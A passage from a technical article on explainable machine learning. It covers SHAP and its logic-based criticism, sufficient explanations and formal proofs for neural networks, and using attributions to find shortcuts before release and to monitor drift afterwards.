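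Removing three features changed XGBoost's output by about 38%, and so did removing 82. The study attributes this to overconfidence too, although the same pattern would appear if the model relied on a few features and both methods had found them. The results do support the study's warning that an accurate model can have poor explanations, since all three models separated the classes almost perfectly on the test records. With so few records, the figures may not hold for other data.

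### Language models as judges

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues tested whether a language model could rate explanations in place of people. In XAI-Arena, GPT-5.4 rated the output of SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, permutation importance and DiCE, a counterfactual method. The explanations covered four types of model trained on synthetic data and three real datasets. In 17,252 evaluations, GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and scored eight qualities from 1 to 7.

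On explanations without charts, clarity averaged 5.70, faithfulness 4.23 and actionability 2.89. SHAP received the highest faithfulness ratings of the five methods, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variance in faithfulness ratings. But the judge could not run the model, and the prompt named the method and the type of model, so the judge could have drawn on what it had learned about SHAP's reputation.

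The researchers compared these ratings with technical tests of SHAP and LIME. The correlation with a deletion test was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test did not get higher faithfulness ratings. The correlation with the stability of feature rankings was 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that much of it could arise because SHAP was generally both more stable than LIME and rated more faithful.

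They also asked 48 people to rate six explanations of one case of predicted customer loss. The correlation between human and machine ratings was 0.69 across 32 averages, one for each of eight qualities in four text-only explanations. For actionability alone it was −0.89, but this was based on only four explanations. The overall agreement suggests a language model could help developers screen explanations for clarity before a user study. It does not validate the faithfulness ratings, because the participants, like the language model, could not run the prediction model.

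### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For an input x, a set of features S is sufficient if

for every possible input z: if z matches x on all features in S, then f(z) = f(x)

The set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation. It resembles an anchor with a precision of exactly 1, but its guarantee holds for every possible input instead of a sample.

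For the loan applicant who scores 0.8, we can find such a set by starting with all three features and trying to release each in turn. Releasing postcode leaves every matching applicant approved. Releasing low debt as well lowers the minimum score to 0.5, still above the threshold of 0.45. Releasing the job too would allow a score of 0.2, so the job has to stay, and a steady job alone is a sufficient explanation.

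SHAP credited low debt only because it was explaining the score, as LIME was in the comparison with Anchors. When SHAP is applied to the decision instead, with average data, it gives the job 0.5 and low debt 0, which agrees with the sufficient explanation.

An input can have more than one sufficient explanation. Suppose another bank approves existing customers who repay on time and new customers who have a guarantor. If an existing customer repays on time and has a guarantor, their approval has two minimal sufficient explanations. One is that they are an existing customer and repay on time. The other is that they repay on time and have a guarantor, since the bank would approve anyone who meets both conditions, whether new or existing.

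### The logic-based criticism of SHAP

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a measure of importance should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. They apply SHAP to the decision itself, so their criticism does not depend on confusing a decision with a score.

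The second bank's rule has the same form as one of their examples. The bank declines an existing customer who has missed payments and a guarantor. The only sufficient explanation is that an existing customer has missed payments, so the guarantor is irrelevant. Yet if all eight combinations of features are equally likely, SHAP gives existing customer −0.25, missed payments −0.375 and guarantor 0.125. The guarantor has a positive value because revealing it first, when the applicant might still be a new customer, raises the average chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.75.

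The ranking can also be wrong by this standard. Suppose a bank charges its employees 4% interest and everyone else 3% with collateral or 7% without. An employee with collateral pays 4% because of the job at the bank, and the collateral makes no difference. If all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives employment a value of 0 and collateral −0.5. Revealing employment first lowers the expected rate from 4.5% to 4%, but revealing it after the collateral raises the rate from 3.5% to 4%, so the two effects cancel out.

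*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extend the criticism to classifiers with more than two classes and to features with more than two values. They add that an adversarial input never changes an irrelevant feature if it changes as few features as possible.

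One reply is that SHAP measures a different kind of importance. The guarantor does raise the chance of approval when the other facts are unknown, and the positive sign reflects this. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects arguments based on the sign, because an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction. This objection is less convincing for the declined customer, who would be approved if she were treated as a new customer, but only because she has a guarantor.

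*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends XAI methods in general rather than answering this criticism in particular. It argues that a misleading case is no reason to abandon a method that is useful overall, and points out that SHAP recovers the effects in linear and additive models. It concedes that interactions make interpretation harder. Both bank examples above depend on interactions. The paper also concedes that nobody can easily measure whether the methods do more good than harm in practice. An engineer who needs a guarantee cannot accept that uncertainty, though a developer looking for ideas about a model may.

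The critics later narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value functions that SHAP uses, not to Shapley values as such. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends replacing existing SHAP scores, where rigour matters most, with Shapley values built on logic-based explanations. One suitable value function sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. The declined customer's two relevant features then get 0.5 each and the guarantor gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the results "corrected SHAP scores". *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a work on database theory, proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible corrections.

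The repair makes attributions agree with sufficient explanations, but it also discards information. For the original loan decision, it assigns low debt an attribution of zero, so a lender who wants to know how debt affects the score needs a different value function. The repair can also take a lot of work, because someone has to establish which sets of features are sufficient.

### Proofs for neural networks

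The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check sufficiency by running them all. For a neural network, a solver has to prove that no change to the released features can alter the decision. The method is otherwise the same. It releases a feature, queries the solver, and fixes the feature again if the decision could change. An image needs hundreds of these queries, and even one can be slow because verifying a neural network is NP-complete.

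*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by starting with a much smaller, abstract version of the network. The method builds this version so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then refines the small network step by step until the explanation is also minimal. A user who runs out of time still has a sufficient explanation, though it is longer than necessary.

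VeriX, an earlier method, looks for pixels that guarantee the classification as long as every other pixel changes by no more than a small set amount ε. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, object that VeriX treats all errors alike, even though mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous for a car than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous alternative.

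ViTaX first ranks the pixels by the size of their gradients for the alternative class. It then searches for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε, with the rest fixed, while

lowest possible score for the true class > highest possible score for the alternative

A solver calculates bounds on both scores over the whole range of changes. If the condition holds for a set of pixels, it also holds for any subset, so each query can halve the search range. An image with 784 pixels needs about ten queries.

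Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets.

| Dataset and network | Method | Time per image | Average features in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | VeriX | 700 seconds | 472 |
| Handwritten digits, simple network | ViTaX | 12 seconds | 121 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | VeriX | 1,536 seconds | 765 |
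| Traffic signs, convolutional network | ViTaX | 47 seconds | 31 |

The smaller sets are not necessarily better explanations, because the two methods guarantee different things. VeriX identifies pixels that must stay fixed, so its guarantee is stronger when the set is smaller. Because ViTaX instead identifies pixels that may change, a smaller set means that its proof allows less change. The ViTaX guarantee also covers only the chosen alternative class. In the version tested, a stop sign could still be misclassified as a third class without violating the guarantee.

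Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on larger networks for handwritten digits, testing ten images per network. These runs used CP-Star, a solver from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so their guarantee may hold only with high probability. When ε rose from about 0.10 to 0.22 of the brightness range, the average number of pixels that could safely change fell from 421 to 91. The largest network had 693,802 parameters and took about a minute per image. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, more than 35 times as many.

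## Using explanations to find model faults before release

Formal proofs still cover only fairly small networks, so most developers have to rely on test results and approximate explanations when preparing a model for release. An approximate explanation can be useful here because it only has to suggest where to look for faults. The developer can then test the suggestion directly, and a false lead wastes some time but does not harm a user.

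### Writing a testable requirement

If explanations are part of the product, the specification has to state what they must achieve. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) merges earlier definitions into a template, in which an explanation is information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. For a smart coffee machine, the target groups could be consumers, maintenance workers and software developers.

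A tester also needs a pass mark. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, recommend measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages, and only one aim per requirement. One requirement in their study was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to check the result.

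"The system shall explain refusals clearly" has the same fault. The bank could replace it with three requirements:

- When the model declines an application, the loan officer sees one change that would reverse the decision within two seconds.
- In a test on 1,000 declined applications, the model approves at least 990 after the stated change.
- In a trial with 20 loan officers, at least 18 correctly identify the change that the explanation describes.

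The first specifies the user, the decision and the time limit. The second sets an error rate that a tester can measure by running the model. The third is separate because an explanation can describe the model accurately and still confuse the officer.

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) adds that a specification should list the decisions that need explaining and the characteristics the model must not use. Under the bank's rule, postcode is one such characteristic.

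Practitioners find such requirements hard to write. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, observed eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck writing requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners disagreed about what counts as an explanation and were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When they validated the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help users. These results are preliminary and come from one company.

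Software can help with the wording of requirements. In a study by Obaidi and colleagues, six practitioners wrote requirements 23.5% faster with a tool based on a language model, and 18 developers rated the results about as highly as requirements written by hand. But the tool can't check whether a requirement matches what users need.

### Leaked labels and redundant features

Researchers have studied the use of explanations in training and pre-release auditing much less than in deployment, according to *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026). Yet many faults come from the training data, and attributions can help find them.

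One such fault is a leaked label, a feature that reveals the answer in the training data but is not available when the model makes a prediction. Suppose the bank's records include the number of reminder letters it sent to each borrower. It sends them only after a missed payment, so a model can use the number to predict default almost perfectly. The model would do well on test records, which contain the same column, but fail on new applicants, who have received no letters. The number of letters would have a much larger attribution than any other feature. A legitimate feature could also dominate, so the developer still has to find out when the bank records the number of letters.

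Attributions are less reliable for deciding which features to remove. Suppose the records store job status in two identical columns, and the trained model gives each half the weight. With average data, job status's SHAP value of 0.225 splits into two of 0.1125, and low debt ranks first at 0.125. A developer who kept only the top feature would discard job status, which determines every loan decision. A safer test is to remove one column at a time and retrain. Removing one copy of the job column would leave accuracy unchanged, and the other copy's attribution would rise to 0.225.

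### The tag on the horse photographs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Researchers call a model's reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

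The best-known machine-learning example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two accurate classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. In photographs of horses, heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for a neural network, but the lower left corner for a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming the picture's source. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not lower the test score.

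The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag changes the output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. It showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One used the horse and rider, two used the tag (one in portrait pictures, the other in landscape), and one used hurdles and other surroundings.

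SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The software padded photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, at least when the shortcut appears in many images and someone compares the heatmaps systematically.

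### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19. Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore reveal the label. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from a region of Spain.

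That drop suggested a fault but did not identify it. The researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image edges, the shoulders or the laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side of the body). The markers' style differed between the two sources.

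To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the features can have a large effect but not how often they do.

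Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use signs of a patient's sex at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify sex on outside X-rays. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own evidence combined an outside test that revealed a problem, heatmaps that suggested causes and edits that confirmed them.

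Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a separate detector for each suspected shortcut and checks whether that detector can distinguish positive from negative images. Detectors for sharpness and contrast could distinguish them in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness, like a patient's age, has no single location that a heatmap could highlight. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that summarises large X-ray collections and selects images for people to check.

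### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below average. A hospital that followed the model could therefore have sent asthma patients home without this care.

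Although neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by removing that feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later applied a GA2M, a generalised additive model with added terms for pairs of features, to data on 14,199 of these patients:

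g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added. β₀ is a constant, each f_j is the curve for one feature, and each f_ij is the joint effect of a pair of features. The model again learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time a doctor could see the term on a graph and set it to zero or redraw it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason.

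This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived.

A faithful attribution for a black-box model's prediction could also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The GA2M's advantage is that people can inspect all its terms and edit one without retraining the rest. But neither kind of explanation can establish that the pattern is a fault, because that depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said that the unedited model was suitable for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions.

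### Shortcuts that the tester does not suspect

Successful cases do not show how often explanations miss a shortcut. To measure this, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether an explanation reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. Most of the attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, gave substantial weight to the background. But the methods did little to reveal wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, heatmaps for the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels.

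In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When the model relied on image backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the heatmap method, and some testers still recommended it. The testers more firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

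In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined shortcuts that the tester does not know about. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from a model that relied on the tag had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map of the tag alone (1 means identical). But heatmaps from a sound model, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

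A tester who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the heatmaps for the faulty and sound models differed under three of the four methods, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a real tester would have only one model and could not make this comparison.

The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives their median willingness to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

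| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV raised some doubt about the faulty model, but probably not enough to stop a release. Its median rating was 3, compared with 4 for the sound model.

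*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Success also depends on which images people inspect. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that studies can exaggerate the value of explanations by showing participants only images that contain the fault. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including a tagged one. If only 1% have a tag, the chance is about 10%.

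### From a suspicion to a test

Developers can combine these methods by using an attribution to form a hypothesis and then changing the input or the data to test it. They should begin with heatmaps for images from every source and class, grouping them if there are too many to inspect individually. They can then state a hypothesis that a test could disprove, such as "adding the tag makes the model predict 'horse'".

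To test it, they add the tag to photographs that do not have one and that the model does not already classify as horses. Adebayo and colleagues call the result the spurious score:

score = P( f(x with the tag) = "horse", given that f(x) ≠ "horse" )

If the tag changes 180 out of 200 answers to "horse", the score is 0.9. In the experiments, a model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every planted signal and class.

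Pasting anything into a photograph can create an input unlike the training data, so the developers also need a comparison such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches. If r out of n random patches have a larger effect than the tag, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). For the two marker swaps, the p-values are 1/1,001 and 5/1,001. If random patches had changed the answer as often as the markers did, the networks might have been reacting to the editing itself.

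If the test confirms the shortcut, the developers can remove the tag from the training photographs, retrain the model and repeat the test. They also need new heatmaps, because the retrained model may rely more on another shortcut, such as the hurdles. In a case like asthma, they also need a doctor to explain why asthma patients survived, because changing the input shows only that the model uses asthma.

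A low score rules out only the shortcut that the developers tested. They can keep the edited photographs and repeat the test on every later version of the model, with a pass mark fixed in advance.

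## Monitoring explanations after release

A model's validation can go out of date after release, but detecting this from outcomes can be slow. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay their loans. Engineers can calculate feature attributions as soon as the model makes a prediction, without knowing the outcome. Some monitoring systems treat attribution drift, a change in these attributions over time, as an early warning that the model is getting worse.

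### The monitoring loop

Monitoring software stores the model's predictions and explanations, regularly compares recent explanations with those from a reference period, and raises an alert if they differ too much. An engineer then looks for the cause and decides whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or leave it alone.

An attribution depends on the input, the model, the baseline and the explanation software, so the stored record has to identify each one exactly. A software update alone can change the attributions, as happened when TreeSHAP switched to a different value function. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the record also needs the random seed and the number of samples. Without these details, nobody can later reproduce the explanation that a rejected applicant received. The stored records also need protection from attackers. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* reviews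 research reporting that attackers can use explanations to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial version of this loop. The service captures a model's inputs and outputs, stores them by the hour and compares them with the training data. It can also calculate SHAP attributions for the captured data. Users can attach an identifier to each request to match the prediction with the real outcome when it arrives. Capturing the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1% in Amazon's tests.

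The right response depends on the cause of the alert. In one of Amazon's examples, an alert about the number of columns prompts an operator to find that another service has changed the format of a feature. The quickest remedy is to return to the previous deployment, because retraining would fit the model to faulty data. In another example, a lender made age optional on its loan application, although every training record included it.

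Drift tests often reveal little about what caused the drift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff start ignoring alerts. It describes a method that maps the causal links between a system's parts and uses Shapley values to trace a change to its likely source. *DriftGuard* (2026), on supply-chain forecasting, claims that changes in SHAP values are more useful than error monitoring alone for identifying the cause of drift and choosing a remedy. Diagnosis demands less of explanations than early warning does, because the engineer already knows that something has changed and can test each suggested cause.

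### A drift statistic

Amazon's service compares the ranking of features in recent data with their ranking in the training data. It uses a statistic called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

DCG = Σ a(f′_i) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(f_i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here f_i is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f′_i is the feature in position i of the recent ranking, and a(f) is the attribution score of feature f in the training data. The logarithm gives the top positions more weight. An NDCG of 1 means the ranking has not changed, and the service raises an alert if the value drops below 0.9.

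Suppose the loan bank scores each feature by its average absolute SHAP value. If half of the applicants have steady jobs, half have low debt and the two are independent, the scores are 0.2 for the job, 0.1 for low debt and 0 for postcode. The ideal discounted cumulative gain (iDCG) is then 0.2/1 + 0.1/1.585 + 0/2 = 0.263. When the bank later retrains the model, the features may rank differently.

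| Ranking after retraining | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| job, low debt, postcode | 1 | no |
| job, postcode, low debt | 0.95 | no |
| low debt, job, postcode | 0.86 | yes |
| postcode, job, low debt | 0.67 | yes |

In the second row, postcode has overtaken low debt, although the bank's specification forbids any influence from postcode. NDCG barely changes because low debt had a fairly small score to begin with. The bank would need a separate alert for any non-zero attribution to postcode. NDCG also stays the same when attributions change in size but not in order.

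### When the reference data change

A new baseline can change the SHAP values even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the bank refreshes its reference data during a recession, and the share of people with steady jobs falls from 50% to 20%. Half of the people in the data still have low debt, independently of their jobs. The table gives the SHAP values for the same applicant's score of 0.8 before and after the refresh, using marginal averages.

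| | 50% with steady jobs | 20% with steady jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Prediction from job alone | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Prediction from low debt alone | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Prediction from both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **SHAP value of job** | **0.225** | **0.36** |
| **SHAP value of low debt** | **0.125** | **0.11** |

After the refresh, revealing the job first adds 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32, and revealing it after the debt adds 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The job's attribution is the average of the two, 0.36, which is 60% higher than before. The model's formula has not changed, although a reviewer could easily conclude from the increase that the model now relies more on employment. Both sets of figures are correct, because each compares the applicant with a different population.

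An engineer can find the cause by rerunning the explanations for the same stored applicants, changing one version at a time. If the old model with the new baseline reproduces the whole change, the model is not responsible. This method only works if the bank kept the old baseline. The total is also a clue, since the attributions now add up to 0.47 instead of 0.35 while the applicant's score is still 0.8.

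Keeping the baseline fixed avoids this false alarm but can hide a real change. Suppose the bank keeps the original reference data while the share of applicants with steady jobs falls to 20%. Each applicant's job attribution is still either 0.175 or 0.225 in size, positive for applicants with steady jobs and negative for the rest, and its average size stays at 0.2. The average size of the low-debt attribution falls slightly, from 0.1 to 0.085, so the ranking is unchanged and NDCG stays at 1. Meanwhile, the share of applicants approved has fallen from 50% to 20%. Averaging the job attributions with their signs would reveal the shift, because that average falls from 0 to −0.12.

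An ordinary check on the inputs would also find it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calls the Population Stability Index (PSI) the dominant tool in industry. The PSI multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Here it is 0.42, well above both customary thresholds, 0.10 and 0.25. These are rules of thumb that ignore sample size. With two categories and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.08 in 5% of comparisons, but with 10,000 applicants that level drops below 0.001.

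Attributions cannot reveal every decline in a model's performance. If a steady job becomes a poorer guide to repayment but the same kinds of people keep applying, the SHAP values stay the same. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The bank will discover it only from repayments or other information about them.

### Comparisons with ordinary monitoring

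Amazon and Google both offer attribution monitoring to help detect possible performance loss. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) argues that nobody has established when changes in attributions reliably indicate such a loss, and that attribution methods can themselves become unreliable on shifted data.

The case for monitoring attributions is that they show how a change in the data affects a particular model. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish the SHAP values of new records from those of validation records. If the classifier does no better than chance, the new data have not detectably changed how the features contribute. With a fixed baseline, any change in a prediction must change at least one attribution, because their total changes too. But attributions can also change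 when predictions don't, for example when a model's prediction is the sum of two features and one rises while the other falls by the same amount.

In one experiment, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2, while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. The model had learned to multiply the two features. With 50,000 records from each period, separate tests on the features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the SHAP values detected one with near certainty. This comparison favors SHAP, because measuring the correlation between the features would also have exposed the change. SHAP has a clearer advantage when a feature that the model ignores changes, because that feature's SHAP values stay at zero and avoid a false alarm.

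None of this shows that the model has become less accurate. An earlier version, by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), presented explanation shift as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance. The 2023 version claims only that explanation shift is better at detecting unusual model behaviour, and it acknowledges theorems showing that a model's decline cannot, in general, be predicted.

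Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether attributions change when accuracy falls. They added noise to the inputs of random forests and XGBoost models and compared the top TreeSHAP features before and after. On a synthetic dataset, one type of noise reduced the AUC from 0.947 to 0.846 for the random forest and from 0.960 to 0.840 for XGBoost. The top three features stayed the same, in the same order, for both models.

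Zafar and colleagues also added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data. At the higher noise level, the random forest's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after, so a reviewer who watched only that list would have missed the harm. But they needed the true outcomes to calculate these error rates, which their monitoring system would not have in live use.

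Zafar and colleagues' system combines SHAP with three other checks: a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a decision tree fitted as a surrogate model. The system raised an alert in all 22 combinations of data, drift and model. In one, the random forest's AUC had only moved from 0.8700 to 0.8699, so SHAP's stability was arguably the right result. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the false alarm rate is unknown because they included no case without drift. They also compared only lists of top features, and a test on the full distribution of SHAP values might have detected more drift.

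### Whether the warning comes early enough

A change in attributions is most useful if it comes before the model fails. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) studied models that classify graphs (networks of points and connections). The models returned sets of possible labels, calibrated to include the right one 90% of the time. The researchers measured the time between the change in attributions and the point when the sets stopped meeting that target.

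They expected an early warning only if the model had a second way to reach the right answer. Suppose a loan model approves anyone with a steady job or a certain postcode, and the job field gradually goes missing from applications. The model still approves an applicant who has both, but once that applicant's job field is missing, the explanation attributes the approval to the postcode instead of the job. The decisions go wrong only when the postcode data deteriorate too.

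The experiments supported this account. In 30 runs of each of four kinds of gradual change, the median warning came 8 to 14.5 steps (batches of 64 graphs) before the failure. A sudden change that removed both routes at once gave no warning. Models without an adequate second route also gave little or no warning under gradual change. The researchers had to add a second attribution measure after the first reacted 14 steps too late to one kind of gradual change, so that part of the result needs independent confirmation.

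Ordinary data-drift tests did about as well on timing. When each method's threshold was set to give no false alarms on a harmless change, a test based on the number of connections gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the first attribution measure. A rise in background connections broke the 90% target in every run. The data-drift tests detected this rise in at least 97% of runs, while the first attribution measure missed it in all 30.

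The attribution measure did better at avoiding false alarms on real Bitcoin transactions. It gave a median warning of 27 steps when the researchers introduced a gradual change, and no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. Two data-drift tests reacted 3 to 5 steps earlier but gave false alarms in two or three of the 15 runs. The data also include a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market, and no method that worked without outcomes gave warning of it. A bank would therefore have reason to run both kinds of test and to keep checking repayments as they arrive.

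### The Lund review

Monitoring results should also influence the earlier stages of a system's life, for example by showing which data to collect before retraining. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, a scoping review that Lund University researchers published in May 2026, examined 219 papers from 2020 to 2025 to see how often research makes such connections. MLOps (machine-learning operations) covers the development and running of machine-learning systems.

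The review's search was broad but not exhaustive. The researchers used only Google Scholar, read the first ten pages of results for each query, and excluded work without peer review, which left out many recent papers. They did not grade the studies' quality. They also searched separately for each use of explanation they had identified in advance, so the number of papers at each stage partly reflects their choice of search terms. The review presents its findings as patterns and gaps, not as statistically representative evidence.

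The many deployment papers in the review concentrate on monitoring by developers and decision support for users. Few papers connect one lifecycle stage with another, and those that do mainly describe how earlier choices affect later stages, such as how filling in missing data affects accuracy. A sharp fall in a feature's importance could prompt developers to repair the data or retrain the model, but researchers rarely set out a procedure for this. According to the review, these gaps result from separate research communities, the lack of a standard format for passing explanations between tools, and academic rewards for new methods rather than integration.

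Researchers have also neglected faithfulness. Technical evaluations in the reviewed papers mostly measure robustness and computing requirements, and researchers often assume that the explanations are correct. Evaluations with people mostly test whether explanations are understandable, and seldom whether anyone can act on them or correct the system. Few projects log explanations systematically, and hardly any monitor their quality while the system is running. An attribution monitor could therefore show stable results for years without anyone having checked whether the attributions were right.

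The review proposes a research agenda for continuous explainability with three aims. The first is to trace how explanations at one stage affect decisions at another, including feedback from deployment to data collection. The second is to test the explanations repeatedly, using shared benchmarks that combine technical measures and user studies. The third is to store explanations in a form that auditors can use, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. The agenda is reasonable, but the review offers no evidence that systems built this way fail less often, and it notes that such long-term benefits are hard to measure.

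### Explainability debt

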